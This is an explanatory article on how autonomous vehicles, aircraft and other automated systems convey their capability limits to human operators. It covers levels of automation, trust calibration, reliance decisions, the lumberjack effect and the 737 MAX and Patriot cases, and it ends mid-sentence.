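# How autonomous machines tell human operators what they cannot do

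## What it means to oversee an autonomous machine

Autonomous machines, which include some cars, drones, ships and robots, carry out tasks and make some of the decisions within them without a person at the controls. The more of the task and its decisions a machine handles without a human, the more autonomous it is. Most still have a human operator, who is responsible for watching the machine or answering its requests, and for stepping in when it meets something it cannot handle. Every such machine has capability limits, meaning conditions in which it performs badly or not at all. An operator who does not know these limits has little basis for deciding when to step in.

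Suppose a driver is on a motorway at dusk, in a car that is steering itself and holding its speed at 108 kilometres an hour, or 30 metres a second. About 120 metres ahead, the driver notices a dark shape in the lane, perhaps a mattress. The dashboard shows the lane lines and the set speed but no obstacles. The car may have detected the shape and be about to slow down, or it may have detected nothing. Stopping takes about 64 metres of hard braking, so the driver has a little under two seconds to work out which before having to brake. Braking at once is also dangerous, because a van is following closely.

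### Operators and levels of automation

How much of this problem falls to the person depends on the machine's design. For road vehicles, the usual reference is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International. It distinguishes three tasks: steering and speed control, watching the road and responding to what appears there, and the fallback, which means taking over or bringing the vehicle to a safe stop when something fails. It defines six levels of automation by whether the person or the system does each task. Most levels also depend on an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions the makers designed the system for.

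| Level | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 (partial automation) | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, supervises, steps in whenever necessary |
| 3 | Does all the driving within its design domain | Stays ready to take over on request |
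| 4 | Does all the driving within its design domain, including the fallback | Need not respond while the system is on |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a typical driver could | Need not respond |

The car in the example has a Level 2 system. According to SAE's magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), its driver is still driving even when their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering. This is because, under the standard, a Level 2 feature cannot recognise or respond to some events, so the driver must do so.

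Between Level 2 and Level 3, some of the work of noticing limits moves from the driver to the car. SAE International expects Level 3 and Level 4 features, but not Level 2 features, to monitor their own design domain and prevent their own use outside it. A Level 3 car that needs visible lane lines may cope with a short faded stretch by following its map or the vehicle ahead. If the lines stay hidden for longer, it issues a takeover request, a signal that the human must resume control. At Level 2 the driver has to notice the missing lines and work out how their absence affects the car. Even at Level 3, some failures occur without a takeover request. If a front tyre bursts, SAE International expects the person in the driver's seat to feel the car pull to one side and act.

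A level describes how labour is divided between human and machine, so a higher level does not mean a more capable machine. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades because almost nothing unexpected can reach them, while a Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather faces a much harder technical problem. The level begins to describe what the machine can do only when combined with the design domain. It also applies to the feature in use rather than the vehicle, so one person can go from driver to passenger and back in a single trip.

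At Level 4 the operator has often left the vehicle. A remote assistant advises a driverless car from a distance without driving it. In SAE International's example, a car stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. The assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the robotaxi company had about 70 assistants on duty at any time in February 2026 for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The assistants do not monitor the cars continuously. They answer requests from the cars, and the driving software can reject their advice. If a car fails to recognise a hazard, it sends no request, so the assistant does not learn of the hazard.

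The remote assistant's role has only recently drawn political attention in the United States. The Office of Senator Markey, which sent questions to seven companies in February 2026, calls it important and little understood. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that some of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and that Markey sees overseas staffing as a risk to safety, privacy and national security.

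A supervisor of several drones or aircraft has a different difficulty, dividing attention among them. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues had 12 airline pilots work at a simulated NASA ground station, each diverting six aircraft at a time to new airports under time pressure. Software recommended a runway for each aircraft. The pilots could check the weather reports and approach charts behind a recommendation, but checking one aircraft left less time for the other five.

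### Reliance and trust

In all these roles the operator repeatedly chooses whether to rely on the machine, by leaving the task to it or following its advice. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two ways this goes wrong. Misuse, which most writers now call overreliance, means relying on a machine beyond its capability. Disuse means neglecting a machine that would have done the task well, and is commonly caused by frequent false alarms. They added a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest. The operator's job is then a by-product of the automation, and misuse and disuse become more likely.

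Both errors have caused harm. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's influential 2004 review, describes how the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the controllers' benefit.

Lee and See's central distinction is between trust and reliance. They define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve some goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. Reliance is what the person then does. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, since an operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, or decide that engaging it isn't worth the effort. Answers to a questionnaire about trust are therefore weak evidence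 of what people will do at the controls.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the machine can do. Lee and See describe this match with three measures. The example of a delivery drone can illustrate them, with the operator's expected success rate as a rough proxy for trust.

*Calibration* is how closely an operator's trust in a machine matches what the machine can do. If a drone completes 90 of every 100 landings, an operator who expects 99 overtrusts it, and one who expects 70 distrusts it.

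*Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose the drone lands successfully 98% of the time in calm air and 60% in gusts, while the operator expects 85% and 80%. The operator's trust has low resolution because it reflects only 5 points of a 38-point difference.

*Specificity* is how closely an operator's trust matches the reliability of each part of the machine at a given time. If the drone holds its route on 99 flights in 100 but avoids overhead wires in only 70 encounters in 100, an operator who expects 85 in 100 for both has low functional specificity. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes from moment to moment. If low sun dazzles the camera for twenty minutes and landing success falls from 90 to 50 in 100, the operator's trust should fall too and then recover, but it will hardly change if it is based only on the monthly record.

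An operator can do well on one measure and badly on the others. For example, if a drone lands successfully 90 times in 100 on average, an operator who expects that rate in any wind is right about the average but underestimates the drone in calm air and overestimates it in gusts.

### When to rely on the machine

What should calibrated trust lead an operator to do? Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army report, start from a plain rule: a rational person relies on an aid when doing so brings the larger gain or the smaller loss. Where all failures cost the same, this means relying on the machine whenever its chance of success in the present situation exceeds one's own. Where they do not, each chance of failure needs weighting by its cost. Let *p* be the machine's chance of handling the situation and *q* the operator's, and let *L*ₘ and *L*ₕ be the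 losses if the machine or the operator fails. The operator should rely on the machine when

(1 − *p*) × *L*ₘ < (1 − *q*) × *L*ₕ.

Weighting each risk by how bad the outcome would be can reverse the answer. Suppose the driver at dusk thinks the car has a 97% chance of dealing with the mattress, while braking by hand has a 95% chance of going well and a 5% chance of a bump from the van behind. The car is more likely to succeed, but hitting the mattress at full speed might be five times as bad as the bump, say 100 against 20. Leaving it to the car then has an expected loss of 3, and braking has an expected loss of 1. On these figures, the driver should brake unless the car's chance of success is above 99%.

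A low chance of success is not always a reason to step in, either. For half of the aircraft in Sadler and colleagues' study, the best available diversion had a 40% to 65% chance of a successful landing at the first attempt. A pilot who rejected a recommendation because 55% sounded poor would have chosen an option that the software rated lower.

In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) apply the same reasoning to detecting faults. Their method needs the rates at which human and machine miss real faults and raise false alarms, the harm each error does, and the prior probability of a fault. The prior is easy to overlook, but it can determine which is the better monitor even when their error rates stay the same. For example, a machine might miss 1% of faults and raise false alarms on 5% of fault-free checks, while a human misses 10% and raises false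 alarms on 1%. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 100, the machine is better when one check in a hundred involves a fault, with an expected harm of about 0.06 per check against the human's 0.11. When only one check in a thousand involves a fault, the human is better, at 0.02 against 0.05.

The rule requires the chance of success *in this situation*, which an average does not give. Suppose a machine succeeds in 90% of cases overall and its operator in 89%. In clear conditions, which make up 80% of cases, the machine succeeds 98% of the time and the operator 90%. In glare, which makes up the other 20%, the machine succeeds 58% of the time and the operator 85%. Someone who knows only the averages will always rely on the machine and succeed in 90 cases out of 100. An operator who also knows about the effect of glare, and takes over when it occurs, will succeed in about 95.

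Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, formalize this comparison for people who receive an AI system's advice. Their baseline is the score from always following either the human or the AI, whichever is better on average. Their benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the two case by case, and the gap between the scores is the most that any combination of human and machine can add. They split a real person's shortfall from the benchmark into the part caused by relying on the AI too often or too rarely and the part caused by relying on it in the wrong cases. In the example above, an operator who leaves 80 cases in 100 to the machine but picks them at random has exactly the right rate of reliance, yet succeeds slightly less than 90% of the time, which is worse than never taking over.

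People's choices depart from the rule in both directions. In experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, students looked at about 200 slides of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. In one experiment, a computerised detector gave its verdict only after the students had answered. They later had to choose whether their own answers or the detector's would earn them cafeteria coupons. Of those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate, 81% still chose their own. In a companion experiment, the detector gave its verdict first. Participants erred on 27% of the slides that the detector got wrong and on 13% of those it got right, which Dzindolet and colleagues read as more misuse than disuse.

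The second reading is weaker than the first. It treats any error made when the aid was wrong as misuse, and Guo and colleagues object to definitions of this kind because a person can judge only how likely the aid is to be right. Someone who followed a 90% accurate detector on every slide would make all of the detector's errors, but might still have had no better policy. The students' preference for their own answers is harder to dismiss, though the stakes were small and some students wrote that they thought it fairer to earn a reward by their own performance.

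In *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002) trace bad decisions about using automation to three sources. Operators may not realise they have a choice, may misjudge how well they or the machine would do, or may knowingly pick the worse option. Telling operators what a machine can do mainly helps with misjudgements, so better information would not prevent every bad decision.

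### What an operator can learn about a machine

Three kinds of information would help with those misjudgements: what the machine can and cannot do in general, how well it can handle the current situation, and why it acts as it does. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report on military AI, lists all three among the things an operator needs.

General knowledge from manuals, training and experience gives the operator a starting estimate. If the driver at dusk had known that the car often misses stationary objects in poor light, the 97% estimate would have been lower before the trip began. Knowing the machine's present state lets the operator adjust that estimate to the current situation. If the dashboard display outlined the mattress, the driver would see at a glance that the car had detected it. Operators can also learn the reasons for the machine's behavior. For example, the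 car might brake late because a dark object on dark asphalt gives the camera too little contrast. That explanation is useless when the driver has two seconds to react, but it lets the driver foresee the same problem on a wet night or in a tunnel.

Sadler and colleagues designed their displays similarly. One version showed only the recommended runway, the next added the probability of a successful landing, and the last added the factors behind that probability. Other researchers have organized such information into layered models of transparency. Transparency is the general term for making a machine's state, plans, reasons, confidence and limits visible to its operator.

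Specialists disagree about when operators should receive information about a machine's limits. The National Academies' committee expects people in fast-moving situations to depend on real-time displays, with explanations mostly improving their understanding for next time. It adds that systems that keep learning will make earlier training out of date. Others, whose view the committee also records, think operators under pressure have no attention to spare for evaluating a machine, so they need the information in briefings beforehand or reviews afterwards. Operators also tend to watch less closely as machines improve, which complicates both proposals.

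Real-time displays have a further weakness, which the committee singles out for research. A system near the limit of its abilities may be unable to detect that it is there. If the car's sensors have missed the mattress, the car has no basis for issuing a warning. A display of detected objects would still help the driver, who could see a mattress on the road but an empty lane on the screen, and realise that the car had missed it. The car contacts a remote assistant only when it detects a difficulty, so the assistant would have no chance to make that comparison.

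## Why the need to know a machine's limits grows with its autonomy

An operator can learn many of a machine's limits by watching it fail. If a warehouse robot drops one box in 50, the people working beside it soon find out that it has trouble with damp cardboard. At one box in 50,000, they learn almost nothing about when it will drop the next, and they have probably stopped looking. Improving the machine therefore removes the operator's easiest way to learn its limits, and gradually weakens the attention and skill the operator would need at the next failure.

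### From fewer failures to weaker oversight

The classic version of this argument is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process plants with some examples from the flight deck. Designers who automate whatever they can, which Parasuraman and Riley later called "abuse", leave the remaining tasks to operators. They must also monitor the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both monitoring and taking over.

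Vigilance experiments have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Plants therefore need alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has stopped working. Making operators log the readings is a weak remedy, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A control system can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank is leaking, for example, the controller may keep opening the inlet valve to hold the level steady. The level looks normal until the valve can open no further, and by then the leak is large. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

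Taking over from a machine requires practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and in a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects. These skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent months monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner. A takeover also calls for more skill than ordinary running, since something has usually already gone wrong. The operator also does not know the plant's current state well. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn what the process was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm does not have that time to prepare.

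Operators also learn how a process behaves mainly by running it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that operators at the time were relying on skills they had gained by running their plants by hand, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. Simulators can replace some of this experience, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. The most successful systems rarely need a human to step in, so they may need the greatest investment in operator training. According to the National Academies' committee, people may also use AI systems in situations the systems were not trained for. Even an accurate knowledge of how such a system has behaved may then be a poor guide to how it will perform on its next job.

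Engineers tend to fix frequent, reproducible faults first, which leaves failures caused by rare and unforeseen combinations of circumstances. These are hard for the machine, though not always for a person. Few drivers would be puzzled by the empty bag that stopped the car in SAE International's example. Operators often struggle with such failures because they are surprised and have little time to respond. Other failures are beyond the operator altogether. Bainbridge pointed out that if a plant uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the task, the person checking its decisions has an impossible job.

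Endsley (2017) describes an automation conundrum in *From Here to Autonomy*. As designers make a system more autonomous, reliable and robust, its operators' situation awareness falls, and they become less likely to be able to take over when needed. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. Operators may not notice their own decline. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, reports a Macquarie University study in which people using automated driving systems overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond, and recognised hazards more slowly than people driving by hand.

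### Evidence for the trade-off

In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues tested part of this argument in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of the work at a given stage of a task or takes on later stages. A medical system, for instance, might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and deliver it through an infusion pump. The experiments measured very different things, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one and calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1.

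| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

As automation increased, routine performance improved but performance after a breakdown got worse. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The evidence on workload and situation awareness is less certain. The trend in workload fell just short of statistical significance. The trend in situation awareness was barely significant, and of the 11 experiments on awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain.

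The trade-off was much steeper in the six experiments in which automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90 there. That figure is based on at most six experiments, but a plausible explanation is that people who still choose each action have to keep track of the situation to do so. *Impact of Automation Levels in Different Information Processing* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which automating decisions and actions improved performance and reduced workload but lowered situation awareness, whereas automating the gathering and analysis of information improved performance.

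The automation in this part of the meta-analysis broke down completely, so the results show more about whether people could resume a task than about whether they would notice a subtle failure. *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) examined whether people notice failures. Its 96 participants monitored several automated displays that were right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. They overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. Unlike a false alarm, a miss does nothing to draw the operator's attention.

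These results may not carry over to professionals, since the participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) had licensed crews carry out procedures in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant, by hand or with a computerised aid at three degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with automation, and the predicted effects on workload and on handling failures did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning had already argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, which would make simple laboratory tasks a poor basis for predictions about control rooms.

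Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the aid never failed. A valve failed to close, and an aid that keeps working may well help a crew deal with that. They also objected that the study had only eight crews and did not measure routine performance, and that its awareness questionnaire asked which plant readings were important rather than what the readings were. The crews' own ratings also suggested that they felt more out of touch at higher degrees of automation.

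The objection about the valve matters most here, because operators need to know a machine's limits for the cases in which the machine itself gets something wrong. But the objection shows only that the experiment was not a full test. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unclear whether the effect applies to complex workplaces. Accident records show that professionals can lose track of what automation is doing. Problems of this kind figured in 58% of the 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents that Gawron listed in 2019. Gawron's list leaves out flights on which automation prevented an accident, so it cannot show whether more automation makes the problem more frequent.

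Results for cars are also mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies find worse workload under partial automation than in manual driving, while others find about the same.

There is even less evidence for generative AI. Pak (2026) points out in *GenAI as Complete Cognitive Automation for Untrained Users at Population Scale* that researchers established the classic effects with people trained for a bounded task, while nearly a billion people now use generative AI without training and for almost anything. It is unknown whether the effects persist, grow or change under those conditions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) nevertheless applies Bainbridge's conclusion to AI agents, arguing that automation leaves people least prepared for the rare cases where their oversight matters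 most.

### A worked example

Suppose that the trade-off does hold. An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters. A machine fails *L* times an hour and flags a share *w* of its failures in time for the operator to act. The operator responds correctly to a flag with probability *r* and catches an unflagged failure with probability *q*. The number of uncaught failures per hour is then

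*L* × [*w*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *q*)].

The first term in the brackets covers failures that the machine flags but the operator mishandles, and the second covers failures that neither catches. Failures here include events like those that *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) describes in aviation, where the automation performs as designed but the result is still unsafe.

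| Invented case | *L* | *w* | *r* | *q* | Uncaught failures per hour | Hours between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older machine, no flags | 0.1 | 0 | – | 0.95 | 0.005 | 200 |
| Better machine, no flags | 0.001 | 0 | – | 0.3 | 0.0007 | about 1,400 |
| Better machine with flags | 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.00022 | about 4,500 |
| The same, but the operator only waits for flags | 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.00028 | about 3,600 |

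The older machine fails every ten hours and its operator misses one failure in 20, while the better machine fails every thousand hours and its operator misses seven in ten. Each failure of the better machine is thus 14 times as likely to go uncaught, but the machine is still about seven times safer overall. Weaker oversight therefore doesn't justify keeping the older machine, but it wastes much of the improvement. If its operator were as alert as the older machine's, the better machine would have one uncaught failure every 20,000 hours instead of about every 1,400.

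The better machine is also more dangerous than the older one if its uncaught failures do more than about seven times as much harm on average. That is conceivable if the remaining failures are the ones nobody foresaw. An operator who moves from one older machine to ten better ones will let through more failures than before, 0.007 an hour, even if *q* stays at 0.3 with ten machines to watch.

In this example, the operator of the better machine also has little chance to learn from experience. The older machine fails about four times in a 40-hour week, and its operator catches nearly all of the failures. The operator of the better machine catches about one failure every 3,300 hours, which is more than a year and a half of full-time work.

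Operators depend more on being told the limits of the better machine, because they catch only 30% of its failures by watching, compared with 95% of the older machine's. In one sense, though, they need to know the limits less, because perfect knowledge could prevent at most 0.0007 uncaught failures an hour on the better machine, compared with 0.005 on the older one.

Flags supply some of the missing information. In the example, they cut uncaught failures by about two-thirds. The machine does not flag a fifth of failures, and these account for most of the uncaught ones that remain.

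People who receive useful flags may start to wait for them. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) reports evidence of this from simulated air traffic control. One aid highlighted aircraft that might conflict, while another provided a higher degree of automation. Participants were worse at detecting failures of the second aid when the highlighting failed too, which suggests that they had relied on the highlighting to decide where to look.

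On the better machine, an operator who waits for flags instead of watching adds few uncaught failures. Even if the operator catches no unflagged failures (*q* = 0), uncaught failures rise only from 0.00022 to 0.00028 an hour, because the operator was catching so few before. That is still well below the 0.0007 without flags. Flags are riskier on a machine that people watch well. Suppose the older machine starts to flag 80% of its failures, and its operator handles 98% of the flags correctly but now catches only half of the other failures. Uncaught failures rise from 0.005 to about 0.012 an hour. These flags reduce uncaught failures only if the operator still catches more than 83% of the unflagged ones.

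The formula has no term for false flags, which take up an operator's time and encourage disuse. It is also hard to know *q*, because failures that go unnoticed are not recorded. Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, recommend taking several measures of each operator in real time and adapting the assistance to the individual. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also treats the quality of oversight as something to measure, but warns that such measurement is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to evaluate performance.

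### If the machine needs no operator

The argument so far assumes that somebody has to step in. One could object that a fully autonomous machine has no such person, so nobody needs to know its limits. The example partly supports this objection. With nobody watching and no flags, the better machine has 0.001 uncaught failures an hour, a fifth of the older machine's rate under close supervision. If it responds to its own flags by stopping safely, and this works 99 times in 100, the rate falls to about 0.00021 an hour, slightly lower than when a human answered the flags.

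Bainbridge accepted this reasoning where stopping is simple and cheap, and recommended automatic shutdown there. Failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. Bainbridge held that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. The objection is strong for a shuttle on an enclosed track but weaker for an aircraft in flight, which cannot simply stop.

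Even for the shuttle, someone has to decide where and when it runs. A machine cannot stop for a failure it does not detect, and such failures make up nearly all of the 0.00021 in the example. People can prevent many of them by keeping the machine away from the conditions that cause them, but only if they know those conditions beforehand. They have hours or weeks to use that knowledge, while the driver at dusk had two seconds.

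Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* places automation failures within a larger system of several people and machines. In a driverless taxi service, for example, a dispatcher needs to know how much rain the cars can handle before sending them out. A technician needs to know how far a camera can shift on its mount before the car starts to miss pedestrians. A remote assistant needs to know which kinds of trouble never trigger a request for help. The passenger may need to know little more than how to stop the car and get out.

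What a person should know about a machine's limits depends on what that person can do about them. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues argue in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (2025) that an overseer needs both enough knowledge to understand the system and the power to intervene. A passenger who knows that the car misjudges wet tram rails can do little about it, while a dispatcher who could change the route may not know about the problem. In the ship research they review, people overseeing a vessel from shore had more difficulty forming an accurate picture of its situation, although experienced operators did better. Saghafian and colleagues also question whether every system needs to be highly autonomous.

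Failures that are rare for one machine are more frequent across a whole fleet. If 3,000 of the better machines ran at once, they would fail about three times an hour in total, often enough for someone with all the records to learn where the limits lie. The manufacturer or the company running the fleet usually has those records, and an operator who sees one machine fail every few months has to learn the limits from whoever holds them.

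## Telling operators the limits before they use the machine

Most operators have some idea of what a machine can do before they first switch it on. Psychologists call this idea a mental model. It comes from manuals and training, but also from salespeople, advertisements, the product's name and, for a robot, its appearance. Huang, Chiou and colleagues, in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, count marketing and sales among the stages at which people's understanding of a machine can form or break down. Operators then revise the model as they use the machine, adding the limits they run into and gradually forgetting those that never come up.

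Car owners learn about driver assistance mostly by trying it out and reading the manual, according to surveys cited in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023). In a 2008 survey, 72% of drivers whose cars had adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the vehicle ahead, were unaware of its limits. DeGuzman's more recent survey suggests that owners now know more, but no more than people who have never used the feature. Both groups overestimated driver assistance more often than they underestimated it.

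### The 737 MAX and the Patriot missile

A machine's maker sometimes knows something about it that its operators do not. The Boeing 737 MAX airliner had a flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. MCAS used one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly on an aircraft that was flying normally. This happened on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing did not tell pilots about MCAS until after the first crash.

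A 2020 report by the US House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had asked the Federal Aviation Administration to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It also found that Boeing had a commercial motive to keep training short, because it had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

Boeing argued on technical grounds that pilots did not need to know the cause, because they had already memorised what to do if the stabiliser (the movable surface on the tail) moved by itself, which was to cut the power to its motor. Boeing assumed that they would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds. But the House committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board reported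 that Boeing's tests had not reproduced the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time.

One flight gives Boeing's argument some support. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. Without knowing about MCAS, they cut power to the stabilizer trim motor and landed safely, though they had a third pilot in the cockpit to help. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee still listed the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training among nine contributing factors, because this made it harder for pilots to respond properly.

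By the time of the Ethiopian crash, Boeing had sent airlines a bulletin and a description of MCAS. The Ethiopian pilots did cut the power to the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser by hand. The power came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's investigators found in a 2020 interim report that Boeing's training for pilots moving to the MAX was inadequate. The US safety board later objected that the final report paid too little attention to the crew's own performance. On either view, a bulletin was a poor substitute for practice, because the crew needed to know how the remedy works at high speed as well as what it is.

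Pilots did not know that their aircraft had MCAS. The crews of Patriot, a US air-defence system, knew what their software did but not how it tended to fail. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

The British Ministry of Defence published its inquiry's findings on the Tornado in 2004. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly was not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They were fully trained, but their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and covered little about threats specific to Iraq or how to spot false alarms.

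The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view of Patriot in 2005. Designers had built the largely automatic system for heavy missile attacks, and the Army had taught its operators to trust the software. But in Iraq, Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, crews would have seen about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so nearly a third of all alarms would have been false. A crew who knew this would have had good reason to check before firing.

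John Hawley, a psychologist who studied Patriot for the US Army, wrote that earlier tests had revealed the misclassification problem, but that operator training had not covered it.

### What a description of the limits changes

These inquiries show what operators lacked but not how much a better briefing would have helped, which experiments can measure. In 2013 Beggiato and Krems reported an experiment in which three matched groups of 17 drivers read different descriptions of the same adaptive cruise control. The first description was correct, the second left out the system's problems, and the third warned of additional problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 kilometres of simulated motorway three times within six weeks.

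Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports how much of a visual side task the drivers did while driving. The researchers reasoned that drivers who expected trouble would do less of it. Correctly informed drivers did less when a situation came up that the system might not handle. Drivers who had read the idealised description did less only after they had experienced a system failure.

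The descriptions also affected trust. It rose steadily among the correctly informed drivers, even though they experienced the same failures as everyone else. Among drivers who had read the idealised description, it fell throughout and did not recover. Those who had read about imaginary problems began with less trust, but it then grew as it did in the correctly informed group. In this experiment, hiding limits did more lasting damage to trust than admitting them, though makers may worry that admitting them will put customers off.

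All three groups' mental models moved towards the correct one as they used the system. But drivers tended to lose awareness of problems they had read about and never encountered, and this awareness was already lower on the second drive. That is harmless when the problem is imaginary, but a driver cannot tell an imaginary problem from a real one that has not happened yet. In a companion study on real roads, 15 drivers read the manual and then made ten trips over two months. They also lost awareness of the real limits they did not encounter, and their trust settled after about three and a half hours of driving. An operator who catches a failure once in 3,300 hours, like the one in the earlier worked example, would settle on a view of the machine long before seeing it fail.

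The thesis therefore recommends periodic reminders, for instance on the car's display, and concludes that leaving drivers to learn by trial and error is not enough. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022) examined how new users' understanding of adaptive cruise control changes with experience. According to DeGuzman's summary, people who had recently bought a car with the feature were significantly more confident in their knowledge after six months. Their test scores were also higher, but only marginally significantly. These owners knew more than people with neither experience nor training, but less than people given training based on a manual. The trained group also took over fastest in a simulator when the system reached a limit, followed by the experienced owners.

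### A list of limits or a reminder of responsibility

Describing all of a machine's limits may give operators too much to remember. Airlines tried something like this when automation arrived in the cockpit, adding text to the operating manuals. Casner and Hutchins, whose 2019 proposals for driver training DeGuzman discusses, regard it as a failure because pilots could not learn and remember so much. Drivers get far less training and are unlikely to do better.

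*Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2022) compared two training videos of about eight minutes each. One covered 20 situations in which adaptive cruise control may not work and 21 in which lane keeping assist, which steers to keep the car in its lane, may not. The other focused on the driver's responsibility and showed only two such situations, each played twice, first with a driver who was looking at a phone and crashed, then with an attentive driver who stepped in. Before the training, just after it and at least four weeks later, the 62 participants watched dashcam clips and said for each one whether they would leave the driving to the car. Half of the 16 clips required a takeover.

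The two videos helped people about equally to tell the two kinds of clip apart, but only participants with no experience of the systems improved. Both videos lowered trust in situations that the car might not handle. The long list was also associated with lower trust in situations that the car should handle, and immediately after training it made people inclined to take over whether or not they needed to. By the follow-up, the two groups no longer differed significantly in their readiness to take over, though both were still readier than before training. Among newcomers who saw the list, 44% became less interested in using the systems, compared with 13% in the other groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. One of these newcomers described the training as "a big list" of situations in which not to use the car's features, and wondered what the point of the features was.

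Training had the reverse effect on nine participants, who said they would now do more distracting things at the wheel. Two of them had seen the list of limits and reasoned that, since they now knew where the systems fail, they could relax everywhere else. Any list of limits carries this risk, because readers may assume it is complete.

What people say about a video clip is weak evidence of what they do in a car. *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), also part of DeGuzman's doctoral work, presents a follow-up with 40 drivers in a simulator. One group saw a version of the list, one saw the responsibility video and one had no training. All the drivers had a monitor that warned them when they looked away for too long. Each driver went through eight events, such as a slower vehicle moving into the lane ahead. In four of them, the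 car could not brake hard enough to avoid a collision.

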